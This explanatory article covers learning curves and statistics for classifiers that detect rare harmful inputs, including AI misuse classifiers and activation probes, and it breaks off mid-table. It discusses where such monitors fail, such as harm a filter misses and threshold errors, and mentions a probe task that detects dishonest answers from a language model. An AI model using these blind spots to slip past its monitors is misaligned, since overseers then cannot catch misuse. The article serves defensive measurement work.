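# Learning curves for classifiers that detect rare harmful inputs, and how adversaries change them

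## What a rare-harm classifier does and what a learning curve predicts

A rare-harm classifier is a program that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless when almost all of them are harmless. Banks run such programs on payments, security firms on files and commands, and AI companies on conversations with language models. Harmful inputs are called positives and harmless ones negatives. Builders train the program on labelled examples, which are inputs that someone has already judged harmful or harmless, and this judging takes time and money. A learning curve shows how the trained classifier's error on new inputs changes with the number of labelled examples. If the curve has a regular shape, builders can measure its early part with the labels they have and work out how many more they would need to reduce the share of harmful inputs the classifier misses to a target.

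### How rare the harm is

The base rate is the share of all inputs that are harmful. The base rate for payment fraud is public because European law requires payment companies to report it. In their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank counted about 17.06 million fraudulent payments among the 111.05 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, which is 0.015%, or roughly 1 in 6,500. For credit transfers the rate was 0.002%. The rate also varied widely among card payments. Fraud made up 0.068% of remote card payments, such as online purchases, and only 0.003% of the rest. A builder therefore has to decide which stream of inputs the classifier will monitor before quoting a base rate.

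Some things AI companies look for in conversations are about as rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01% of messages, and signs of suicidal thinking or intent at 0.05%. Detecting these messages is much the same problem as detecting misuse, though a person in distress is not misusing the model. OpenAI cautioned that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can noticeably change the reported figure.

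Anthropic, the company behind Claude, built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop deliberate misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one checking the user's input and the other checking the model's answer as it is generated. Anthropic then moved to a two-stage system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A probe, which is a small classifier that uses the language model's internal activations, screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier that needs more compute. In a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. The 2025 version had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.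 The flag rate alone doesn't show how many of the flagged queries were harmful.

### Misses, false alarms and precision

A rare-harm classifier usually gives each input a score and flags the inputs that score above a threshold. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier misses. Recall is the share it catches, or one minus the FNR. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

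An FNR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1% both look low. On a stream of 10 million inputs, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier with these error rates would produce the following counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,949 | 9,989,051 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier misses 50 harmful inputs and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are in fact harmful, is 950 out of 10,949, or about 8.7%. Someone who reviews the flags by hand will open between eleven and twelve of them for each real case. In general, with π for the base rate,

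precision = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)·FPR].

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the FPR is tiny too. In this example, the FPR would have to fall below about 0.01%, a tenth of its current value, for half the flagged inputs to be harmful at the same recall.

People tend to look at the low FPR and forget the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The security researcher Stefan Axelsson illustrated it with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% FPR. Even if the test catches every patient, only about 1 in 100 people who test positive is ill. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for detecting malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its builders had expected. They traced this to the base rate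 and advised against letting such a model raise alerts directly, at least without some further filter.

Precision measured on a test set can mislead for the same reason. With the same FNR and FPR, the classifier above would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that was 50% harmful and about 91% on one that was 1% harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, addresses this by computing precision from recall, FPR and a stated deployment base rate.

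Whether 8.7% is good enough depends on what a flag does. If it blocks the user, one harmless input in a thousand is wrongly refused. If it only sends the input to a second, more careful check, a builder can tolerate many more false flags, which is why Cunningham and colleagues could let their probe escalate 5.5% of traffic. On 10 million inputs, that would be 550,000 escalations and 5,000 final flags. If 1 in 10,000 of those inputs were harmful, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be 1,000 harmful inputs, so at most 20% of the final flags could be correct, even with perfect recall.

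Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right, is nearly useless here. The classifier in the example is 99.90% accurate. A program that flags nothing would score higher, at 99.99%, because its only errors are the 1,000 harmful inputs it misses. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made a related point with twenty cases. They held recall at 0.6 and FPR at 0.4 and changed only the mix, from ten positives and ten negatives to five positives and fifteen negatives. Accuracy stayed at 0.6, while precision fell from 0.6 to 0.33.

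### The threshold and the ROC curve

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, so an FNR means little without its FPR. Builders commonly fix the FPR first, because it determines how many harmless users they will inconvenience. When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers, they set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Since hardly any of those chats can concern weapons of mass destruction, this fixes the FPR at close to 0.1%.

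The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the whole trade-off. It plots recall against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one: 0.5 for guesswork, 1 for a perfect ranking. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it in a form that makes its weakness for rare harm easy to see:

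AUROC = 1 − (average FPR, with the threshold placed at the score of each harmful input in turn).

An AUROC of 0.99 thus means an average FPR of 1%, which in the running example is 100,000 false alarms. Two classifiers with this AUROC can still perform very differently at a low FPR. One might score 99% of harmful inputs above every harmless one and the remaining 1% below them all. Another might score every harmful input above 99% of the harmless ones but below the other 1%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the first misses 1% of the harmful inputs and the second misses all of them.

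In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list ill-chosen performance measures among ten common pitfalls. All thirty of the leading security papers they examined had at least three of the ten. They illustrate the problem with an artificial dataset that has one positive for every hundred negatives, where the ROC curve looks excellent but precision is too low for many security uses. Many authors, including Saito and Rehmsmeier, propose plotting precision against recall instead. McDermott and colleagues reject this as a general rule for rare classes. They show that the area under the precision-recall curve gives more credit for correcting errors among high-scoring inputs than among low-scoring ones. When a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, the harmful inputs with low scores matter most, so the measure favors the wrong corrections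 however rare the class is.

A builder who knows how many false alarms are acceptable doesn't really need either area. The builder can fix the FPR at that level and measure the FNR there, which is the error worth forecasting.

### What a learning curve is

Suppose a builder draws n labelled examples at random, trains a classifier on them, sets its threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, and measures the FNR on a very large number of new inputs. A second draw of n examples would give a slightly different classifier and a slightly different FNR. The learning curve at n is the average over all the training sets of size n that the builder might have drawn. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as

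R̄ₙ(A) = E[ R(A(Sₙ)) ],

where Sₙ is a random training set of n examples, A is the training procedure, A(Sₙ) is the classifier that comes out, R is that classifier's expected error on new inputs, and E is the average over training sets. Their definition allows any measure of error. For missed harm, R is the FNR, so the inner average runs over harmful inputs only.

The averaging matters because the result from a single training set can fall far from the curve. If a builder trains once on 1,000 examples and once on 2,000, and the FNR rises, the cause may just be an unlucky sample.

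Machine-learning practitioners often also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against the number of training steps or passes over one fixed dataset, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. A flat training curve indicates that more passes over the same examples will achieve little, but not whether new examples would help. A learning curve requires at least one complete training run for each dataset size it plots.

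### The power law with a floor

The formula that forecasters most often try first is a power law with a floor:

FNR(n) = c + a·n^(−b).

The floor c is the FNR that remains however many labels the builder adds. It may exist because some harmful inputs have the same features as harmless ones, or because the model is too simple to separate them. The term a·n^(−b) is the part of the FNR that more labels can reduce. The scale a sets its size at a given n, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks. Doubling the labels divides it by 2^b. On logarithmic axes, a pure power law is a straight line with slope −b. With a floor, the curve levels off towards c, and only the excess FNR(n) − c follows a straight line. The values of a, b and c apply only to the FPR at which they were fitted. If the builder accepts more false alarms, the FNR drops at every n, and the builder needs to fit the curve again.

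A made-up case shows how much depends on the exponent. Let the floor be 1% and let the classifier reach an FNR of 5% at 10,000 labels, which means 50 misses in the running example. If b is 0.5 (and a is 4), the FNR falls to 3% at 40,000 labels and to 2% at 160,000. If b is 0.25 (and a is 0.4), the curve passes through the same 5% at 10,000 labels, but it takes 160,000 to reach 3% and 2.56 million to reach 2%. A builder with a single measurement at 10,000 could not tell these futures apart. And if the floor were 2% instead of 1%, no number of labels would bring the FNR down to 2%. Solving the formula for n gives the label count for any target above the floor:

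n = (a / (target − c))^(1/b).

Viering and Loog consider it nearly necessary to allow for a floor in hard real-world problems, and they report that a power law with a floor often fits well in studies comparing formulas. Theory often supports power laws too, though it also allows for faster, exponential decline. But they list fourteen candidate formulas in their review and conclude that none is universal. On some learning curves, performance even gets worse with more data over part of the range. A builder who assumes a power law therefore has to check it against measurements.

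### What the forecast assumes

The definition of the curve also depends on a more basic assumption, that the n training examples and the future inputs are all independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning they are separate draws from one unchanging distribution. Independence fails when, for example, a thousand of the labelled frauds come from one gang using one script, because those labels carry much less information than a thousand unrelated ones. The distribution changes when the labels come from a different source or time than the traffic.

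Arp and colleagues say that sampling from the true distribution is extremely difficult in many security applications and sometimes impossible. They also point out that researchers who randomly split several years of malware into training and test sets train the detector on some samples that are newer than those it is tested on, and so overestimate how well it would have worked at the time. A random split can hide the sampling problem because it makes the i.i.d. assumption very nearly true within the experiment, whether or not it holds in deployment.

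A forecaster who accepts the assumption wants to know how many labels are needed to reach a given miss rate, or what miss rate to expect from a given labelling budget. Viering and Loog cite work in machine translation and medicine that extrapolates learning curves to answer such questions. They also cite a scheme that assigns a cost to each label and each error to find the point where further labelling would cost more than it saves by reducing errors.

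It is harder to predict how long the forecast will hold, because a learning curve plots performance against the number of labels, not time. European payment fraud shows how quickly inputs can change. According to the EBA and ECB, the fraud rate for credit transfers, by number of payments, was 0.002% in both 2023 and 2024. Yet the share of those frauds in which the criminal talked the victim into making the payment rose from 55% to 71%. A classifier trained on labels from 2023 would have faced a different mix of fraud a year later, even though the base rate was the same. This kind of change is called drift. Some drift has nothing to do with the classifier, but fraudsters and other adversaries also watch what gets through and adapt their inputs, so a classifier's success can help shift the distribution its forecast depends on.

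## How many labelled examples a rare class needs

If traffic never changed, a builder could plan the labelling by working out how many harmful examples the classifier needs, then how many inputs someone must label to find them. In the simplest theory, the rarity of the harm affects only the second number. *Precision-Recall versus Accuracy and the Role of Large Data Sets* (Juba and Le, 2019) derives this from a standard result about accuracy.

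### From accuracy to precision and recall

The standard result depends on how flexible the classifier is, which learning theorists measure by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension d of a family of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines on a plane can split three points that aren't in a row into two classes in all eight possible ways, but they can't split any four points in all sixteen ways, so d is 3. For many families, d is roughly the number of adjustable parameters.

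Suppose that some classifier in the family labels every input correctly. Then a number of random examples of the order of

(d + log 1/δ) / ε_acc

is enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that any classifier in the family that fits all the examples is wrong on at most a share ε_acc of new inputs. The base rate appears nowhere in this formula, but a low overall error means little when harm is rare.

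Juba and Le therefore asked how low the overall error has to be before precision and recall are both good. Write μ for the base rate, and let ε be the larger of the FNR and one minus precision. They proved that whenever precision is above one half,

με ≤ ε_acc ≤ 3με.

Missed harmful inputs make up at most a share μ of the traffic, because only that share is harmful. If more than half the flags are correct, there are also fewer false alarms than harmful inputs, so both kinds of error are on the scale of μ. For example, if 1,000 of 10 million inputs are harmful, a classifier with 90% precision and 90% recall misses 100 and raises 100 false alarms. Those 200 errors are 0.002% of the traffic, between με (0.001%) and 3με (0.003%).

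Substituting με for the overall error gives the number of examples needed, up to a constant factor:

n ≈ (d + log 1/δ) / (με).

With d = 100, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10 million inputs, which would contain about 1,000 positives. This ignores the logarithm, which is only about 3 at 95% confidence. If the harm were ten times as common, 1 million inputs would be enough, and they would also contain about 1,000 positives. The number of positives doesn't depend on the base rate, because multiplying n by μ cancels it and leaves (d + log 1/δ)/ε. Halving ε doubles both the number of inputs and the number of positives. Since the formula leaves out constants, these figures are only orders of magnitude.

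The result assumes that the examples are i.i.d. draws from live traffic, so the formula doesn't directly cover a training set collected with a filter. It also requires precision above one half, which excludes the classifier in the earlier table, whose precision is 8.7%. The proof that this many examples are necessary concerns the worst case. With far fewer, some classifier that fits every example may still fall short on precision or recall, but a good training procedure may never pick that classifier. Juba and Le also prove a looser guarantee for the case where no classifier in the family is perfect. It bounds the error within a constant multiple of the best achievable, and the factor 1/μ remains.

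The worst case can be very pessimistic for large models. A linear probe that reads 4,000 activation values has a VC dimension of about 4,000, so the formula would call for 40,000 positives at ε = 0.1. Yet Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on between 1 and 10 positives and concluded that useful probes may be possible with that few, though they caution that one of their two tasks, spam detection, is easy for a modern language model. Juba and Le advise using prior knowledge when data is short, and a probe arguably does this, because the language model has already learned features that separate many kinds of text. The formula is more useful for estimating how the number of labels needed grows as the class gets rarer than for predicting the number itself, which a builder has to find by measuring a learning curve.

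### More data against resampling

Many practitioners try to make up for a shortage of positives by resampling the training set. Undersampling drops negatives, oversampling duplicates positives, and SMOTE creates artificial positives that lie between similar real ones. Juba and Le argue that these methods shouldn't improve precision and recall in general, because the obstacle is a lack of data rather than class imbalance.

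To test this, they divided each of four datasets into ten parts. They trained classifiers on one part, with and without resampling, and on eight parts without it, then tested them all on the remaining part. The largest dataset had about a million examples from drug discovery. The table below shows the results on that dataset, without resampling, for k-nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. The three middle rows come from a follow-up experiment with intermediate training set sizes.

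| Training examples | Precision | Recall | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 47% |
| 250,000 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 500,000 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 37% |
| 950,000 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 36% |

None of the eight resampling methods achieved anything similar with 50,000 examples. Oversampling raised precision to 0.72 but lowered recall to 0.37. Undersampling raised recall to 0.77 but lowered precision to 0.0017, or nearly 600 flags for each correct one. Excluding random forest classifiers, only 7 of 96 combinations of method, dataset and classifier improved both precision and recall.

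The k-nearest-neighbour results fit the argument but don't test the formula, since Juba and Le note that the method has no finite VC dimension. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are harder to reconcile with the argument. On the drug-discovery data, one SMOTE variant with 50,000 examples reached a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.90. With 950,000 examples and no resampling, the random forest had the same precision but a recall of only 0.77. Juba and Le think this is because researchers designed the resampling methods around decision trees. A builder who skipped resampling here would have labelled 900,000 more examples and got a worse result. Resampling takes little effort, so it makes sense to try it before buying labels, but not to count on it in a forecast.

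### Why positives carry most of the information

Statisticians reached a similar conclusion about positives by studying logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Many linear probes are logistic regressions. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) used a dataset about wars, with one entry for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of the 303,814 entries were for pairs at war.

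The uncertainty in the estimated weights depends on both classes, but unequally. If xᵢ is the row of features for example i and pᵢ is its probability of being positive, the variance of the estimates is

V = [ Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢ′xᵢ ]⁻¹.

Each example adds to the sum in proportion to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest when pᵢ is one half. An input with a probability of 0.2 adds 160 times as much as one with a probability of 0.001, if their features are of similar size. In rare-event data nearly all the probabilities are small, and positives tend to have larger ones than negatives. An extra positive therefore usually reduces the variance more than an extra negative.

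In *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, Wang (2020) showed that when a class becomes rarer as the dataset grows, the typical error in the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of positives, however many negatives there are. In a simulation, Wang increased the dataset from 1,000 examples with about 20 positives to 1 million with about 160. The mean squared error of the slope fell about ninefold, which is close to the eightfold increase in positives and far less than the thousandfold increase in data.

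A small set of positives also tends to cause misses. King and Zeng explain this with inputs ordered by a single feature, with most positives at the high end. A handful of positives will probably not include the least typical ones, so the lowest positive in the sample is higher than the lowest in the population. The sample has many negatives, so its highest negative is very close to the highest in the population. A boundary fitted to this sample is too close to the positives, and the model gives harmful inputs probabilities that are too low.

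### How many negatives to keep

Because each negative contributes so little, King and Zeng recommend collecting every positive and a random sample of negatives. The value of another negative starts to fall once negatives outnumber positives, and King and Zeng see little reason to collect more than about two to five per positive. In a study like theirs, this would save around 99% of the variable cost of collecting data. Wang proves that, in the limit of large samples, dropping negatives does not make the estimates worse if those that remain still greatly outnumber the positives. In a simulation with about 400 positives in 100,000 examples, cutting the negatives to the number of positives made the estimates noticeably worse. Keeping more than a tenth of the negatives, or about 25 per positive, was almost as good as keeping them all.

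Dropping negatives makes harm look more common than it is, so the model's probabilities come out too high. King and Zeng describe a standard correction. If s is the share of positives in the training set, the builder subtracts

ln[ ((1 − μ)/μ) · (s/(1 − s)) ]

from the model's constant term. With 1,000 positives, 5,000 negatives and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 7.6, which divides the predicted odds of harm by 2,000. Every input's score moves by the same amount, so the ranking and the ROC curve stay as they were. A builder who sets the threshold by measuring the FPR on real traffic can skip the correction, but one who reads the scores as probabilities cannot. Juba and Le describe no such adjustment for their undersampled classifiers, and this probably accounts for some of the very low precision they found.

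Duplicating positives adds no information. Wang shows that making a random number of copies of each one can increase the variance of the estimates by up to 25%, because it arbitrarily gives some positives more weight than others.

Juba and Le agree with the statisticians that the number of positives needed doesn't depend on rarity. Unlike the statisticians, they argue that a vast number of negatives is necessary to rule out classifiers that would raise too many false alarms. Applying the standard bound to harmful and harmless inputs separately makes the two positions easier to compare. Missing at most a share ε of the harm takes on the order of d/ε positives, and keeping the FPR below f takes on the order of d/f negatives. For 90% precision and 90% recall at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the FPR has to be about 0.001%. With d = 100, that means 1,000 positives and 10 million negatives. If the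 builder can accept an FPR of 0.1%, the same 1,000 positives and 100,000 negatives are enough, though precision will be only about 8%.

Logistic regression can work with fewer negatives because it assumes that the probability follows a particular formula. If the formula is right, a few thousand ordinary negatives determine the weights, which also determine the score of every unusual input. The VC analysis doesn't assume a formula, so it has to allow for the possibility that a harmless input unlike any in training might trigger the classifier. In real traffic the formula is only approximately right, so extra negatives give some protection against these false positives.

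Harmless examples are also easy to collect. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a builder can label 100,000 random inputs harmless without checking them and mislabel only about ten. This stops working at larger scales, because ten million unchecked inputs would include about 1,000 mislabelled harmful ones, as many as the builder's whole set of known positives.

Tyagi and Heimersheim measured how much adding negatives helps when positives are very scarce. They trained probes to detect spam emails, once with equal numbers of each class and once with 1,750 negatives. With 1 to 10 positives, the additional negatives raised recall at an FPR of 1% by 0.093 on average for the best five probes. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was only 0.015. On a second task, detecting dishonest answers from a language model, using 340 negatives raised recall by 0.034 and 0.041 for the same two ranges, so the gain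 didn't shrink as positives increased. When they tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives slightly reduced recall. They compared large sets of negatives only with equal numbers, so their results don't show whether King and Zeng's five negatives per positive would have done just as well.

### Finding the positives

Labelling random traffic is the simplest way to collect positives and the only one that gives an unbiased sample of them, but it is impractical when the harm is very rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a builder who wants 1,000 positives has to label about 10 million inputs, which takes nearly 28,000 hours at ten seconds each.

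A basic filter, such as a keyword search or an older classifier, can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If 1 in 20 of the inputs that pass the filter is harmful, the builder finds 1,000 positives with 20,000 labels, a five-hundredth of the number needed without the filter. The filter still has to scan at least 10 million inputs, but it does so automatically. Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, used a related approach to decide which advertisements a large language model should review. They selected candidates with simple rules, removed duplicates and grouped similar ads. The model then reviewed one ad from each group, and they applied its verdict to the rest. This cut the number of reviews more than a thousandfold, with twice the recall of a baseline that used no language model. A builder could choose training examples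 in the same way. Grouping also reduces the problem of a thousand near-identical frauds from one gang, although copying a verdict to a thousand similar ads still gives the builder only one judgement.

Harm that a filter misses is absent from any data collected with it. Suppose that a filter catches 80% of the harm, and that a classifier trained on what it catches misses all of the other 20% because it looks so different. If the classifier catches 95% of the harm that the filter finds, it catches 76% of all harm, so its true FNR is 24%. A test set collected with the same filter would show an FNR of 5%. As more labels from the filter were added, the measured FNR would head towards zero, but the true FNR would never fall below 20%.

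What a filter will leave out is hard to predict. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of a search for news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to search for, and articles that use "birth control" are heavily skewed towards Catholic perspectives, even though the phrase looks precise. King and Zeng warn about a related problem with comparing liver-cancer patients from a local hospital to randomly chosen people without the disease. The patients also differ in having sought care and found the right specialist, so the model may learn to recognize people who go to doctors. Similarly, a classifier trained on keyword-selected positives and random negatives may learn little more than the keywords. Adding negatives that also passed the filter makes the keywords less useful for separating the classes, but it doesn't recover the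 harmful inputs that the filter missed.

Active learning uses the classifier itself, instead of a fixed filter, to select the inputs that a person labels next. The builder trains the classifier on a few labelled examples, has a person label the inputs it selects, and retrains it with the new labels. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used active learning to capture rare events when it built its content-moderation system. The usual strategy is to select the inputs with the least certain predictions. This can fail if the first examples cover only some kinds of harm, because the classifier may misclassify the other kinds with high confidence, in which case they will never be selected for labelling.

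Silcock and Löwe tested this on social media comments, of which 1.34% were hate speech directed at a religious group. They started a classifier with 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 comments from outside the target class. They then labelled another 1,000 comments using each selection strategy, repeated every run 25 times, and measured recall on hate speech against the other religions. The final classifier caught 17% of this hate speech when the extra comments were chosen at random, and 2% when they were the ones with the least certain predictions. It caught 55% with discriminative active learning, which picks the inputs that look least like those already labelled. This strategy found 101 hateful comments among the 1,000 it selected, where random sampling would have found around ten, and 94 of the 101 were about religions missing from the starting set.

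The starting set explains only part of the poor result. Even with 50 starting examples drawn from all the religious groups, the least-certain strategy caught only 5% of the hate speech, while discriminative active learning caught 55%. Every strategy also had a precision below 0.2 on this task. Results were much better on an easier task, where the classifier had to find rare news articles on world affairs or sports after starting with only world affairs. All eight active strategies found between 86% and 91% of the sports articles, and random sampling found 56%. With just two datasets, Silcock and Löwe could not say what makes a task easier. A builder could not rely on overall scores to spot the problem either, because a classifier can do well on the most common kinds of harm and miss the rest.

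Their 1% rate is also a hundred times higher than the 1 in 10,000 used above. At the lower rate, almost everything that looks unlike the labelled examples will be harmless, so discriminative active learning might use nearly all its labels on unusual but harmless inputs. There is little evidence on such cases. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) reports that earlier research on active learning with large pretrained models had not systematically examined imbalanced classes. A builder who uses active learning or a filter will also need separate labels for testing, because the training labels no longer represent the traffic.

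Builders can also generate synthetic positives instead of searching for more real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave a language model between 1 and 10 real spam emails and had it write more. Doubling the positives this way raised recall at an FPR of 1% by 0.104 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the real emails would have. Generating ten or twenty times as many made performance worse, especially when they started with very few real examples. They suspect that the probes began to learn the generating model's style, and they also found that some of the generated emails were nearly the same. On this evidence, a builder with ten real positives can get the benefit of about twenty. Variations on known spam are also unlikely to supply the kinds of harm that a filter has missed.

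## Measuring a low false-negative rate

To measure a point on the learning curve, the builder first sets aside harmful test inputs for counting misses and harmless ones for setting thresholds. The builder then trains a classifier on n of the remaining examples and sets its threshold so that 0.1% of the harmless test inputs score above it. The measured FNR is the share of harmful test inputs that score below the threshold, averaged over several draws of n examples. Measuring five values of n with five draws each takes 25 training runs, but all 25 classifiers can share the same test data.

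Averaging over draws evens out luck in the training data but not in the test data. If the harmful inputs in a shared test set happen to be easy, every point on the curve will be too low. Sharing a test set does make the points easier to compare with one another, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains for tests of language models. Suppose one classifier misses 50 of 1,000 harmful inputs and another, trained on more data, misses 30 of 1,000. With separate test sets, the improvement is 2 percentage points, give or take 1.7. With the same test set and 25 misses in common, the margin shrinks to 1.1.

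### Counting misses

Let N be the number of harmful inputs in the test set and k the number the classifier misses. The estimated FNR is k/N. If the inputs are independent draws and the true FNR is p, then k follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the estimate is

√( p(1 − p) / N ).

The textbook 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, puts k/N in place of p and extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 264 of 300 positives. Its measured FNR is 12%, and the Wald interval runs from 8.3% to 15.7%. With only 30 positives and the same measured rate, the interval would run from 0.4% to 23.6%.

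This formula works badly when misses are few. For 3 misses in 300, it gives an interval from −0.1% to 2.1%, and for no misses it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the classifier is certain never to miss. The Wilson interval works better because it roughly amounts to adding two misses and two catches to the test results. For 3 misses in 300, it runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. In Anglin's simulations, the least accurate methods were the Wald interval and the simplest form of bootstrap, which resamples the test data many times. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

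The case of no misses has a simple solution. A classifier with a true FNR of p catches all N positives with probability (1 − p)^N. The largest p that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

By the rule of three, a classifier that misses none of 300 positives probably has a false-negative rate below 1%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 300 positives by random sampling takes about 3 million inputs.

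Even a good classifier will often fail such a test. One with a true FNR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 positives. Each miss raises how many positives the builder needs to support the same claim.

| Misses found | Positives needed to show an FNR below 1% | Random inputs needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 470 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 770 | 7.7 million |
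| 5 | 1,050 | 10.5 million |

For an FNR that isn't close to zero, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of random inputs needed grows in proportion to

p(1 − p) / (w²π),

where w is the precision the builder wants and π is the base rate. To measure an FNR of 5% with a standard error of 1 percentage point, a builder needs 475 positives, and so 4.75 million random inputs. The same formula for accuracy has no π in it, which is why accuracy is so much cheaper to measure.

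A learning curve usually needs a fixed relative precision instead, because its lower points are used to judge whether the error is still falling. The relative standard error is about one over the square root of the number of misses, so a precision of 10% requires about 100 misses. Getting that many takes roughly 2,000 positives when the FNR is 5% and 10,000 when it is 1%. The most positives are therefore needed at the low end of the curve, which is also the most useful part for forecasting the target. When the builder later fits a formula to the points, the noisier ones should get less weight.

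In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that read transcripts of AI agents taking tests and look for flaws in the tests, such as answers left where the agent could find them. They recommend collecting about 100 verified positives, which is enough to estimate a recall of 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points. If 10% of transcripts have a flaw, someone has to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100 positives. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, they would have to read about a million.

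A hundred positives are enough to distinguish a useful scanner from a poor one, but not an FNR of 5% from one of 10%, because five misses in 100 give a Wilson interval from 2.2% to 11.2%. Mohl and colleagues had trouble reaching their target. Although they picked many transcripts that the scanners had flagged, they had 62, 20, 19 and 10 verified positives for the four kinds of flaw.

### The threshold is an estimate too

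Harmless inputs are plentiful, but few of them score high enough to help set a strict threshold. Out of 10,000 harmless test inputs, only about 10 score above the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%. An exact binomial interval for 10 in 10,000 runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the true FPR could be half of what the builder intended or nearly double. On the 10 million inputs of the running example, that range corresponds to 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms. With 100,000 harmless test inputs, the interval narrows to 0.08% to 0.12%.

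An error in the threshold also shifts the FNR. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an FNR of 5% at an FPR of exactly 0.1%. If the threshold actually gives an FPR of 0.05%, the FNR is 7.4%, and if it gives 0.18%, the FNR is 3.4%. Each classifier on the learning curve needs its own threshold, so these errors can move points up or down by more than the improvement the builder is trying to detect. The interval for k/N doesn't account for them.

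Arandelović (2014), in *A Framework for Improving the Performance of Verification Algorithms*, argues that setting a threshold directly from data is inherently unreliable when the target FPR is low, because nearly all the examples lie far from the threshold and give little information about where it should be. He proposes fitting a statistical distribution to all the scores and reading the threshold off its tail, and tests this on face recognition. This uses the data more fully, but the threshold depends on the fitted distribution being accurate in the tail, where there are few examples to check it against.

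A builder who mainly wants to avoid exceeding the FPR limit can choose a stricter threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* methods minimize one error rate while capping the other. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) sets the threshold at a rank among the held-out harmless scores that keeps the true FPR below the cap with a specified probability. By the binomial formula, a builder with 10,000 harmless inputs who wants 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1% would set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. In the bell-curve example, this would raise the FNR from 5% to about 7%. With fewer than about 3,000 harmless inputs, even the highest score doesn't give 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

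Using unchecked traffic in place of labelled negatives is risky here. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 inputs contains about one harmful input, which will probably be among the ten with the highest scores. The builder can fix this quickly by reading the few dozen highest-scoring inputs and removing any that are harmful.

### Sampling by score band

Since harmful inputs tend to get high scores, a builder can save labels by dividing traffic into score bands and labelling a larger share of the higher ones. The builder then weights each labelled input by its band's sampling rate, so if 1 in 20 inputs from a band are labelled, each harmful one found there counts as 20. The table applies this method to the running example, with 11,000 labels and made-up results.

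| Score band | Inputs | Labelled | Harmful inputs found | Estimated harmful inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,949 | 1,000 | 87 | 953 |
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 40 |
| All lower scores | 9,889,051 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

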